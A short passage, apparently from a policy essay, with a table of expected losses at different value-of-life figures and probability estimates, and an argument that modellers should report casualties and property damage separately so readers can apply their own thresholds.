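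| Value of a life | Total loss | Expected loss at 0.5% | Expected loss at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $40 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $10 million | $120 billion | $0.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| $20 million | $220 billion | $1.1 billion | $4.4 billion |

At $2 million per life, the precaution isn't worth its cost on either the best or the cautious estimate of the probability, and at $20 million it is worth it on both. The choice of estimate changes the answer only at $10 million. People who use either of the other values don't need to agree on the probability, at least if it lies between the two estimates.

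Readers can do such calculations themselves if modellers publish deaths, injuries and property damage separately instead of combining them into one dollar figure. They could also apply California's limit of 50 casualties, the draft's limit of 100, or one of their own.
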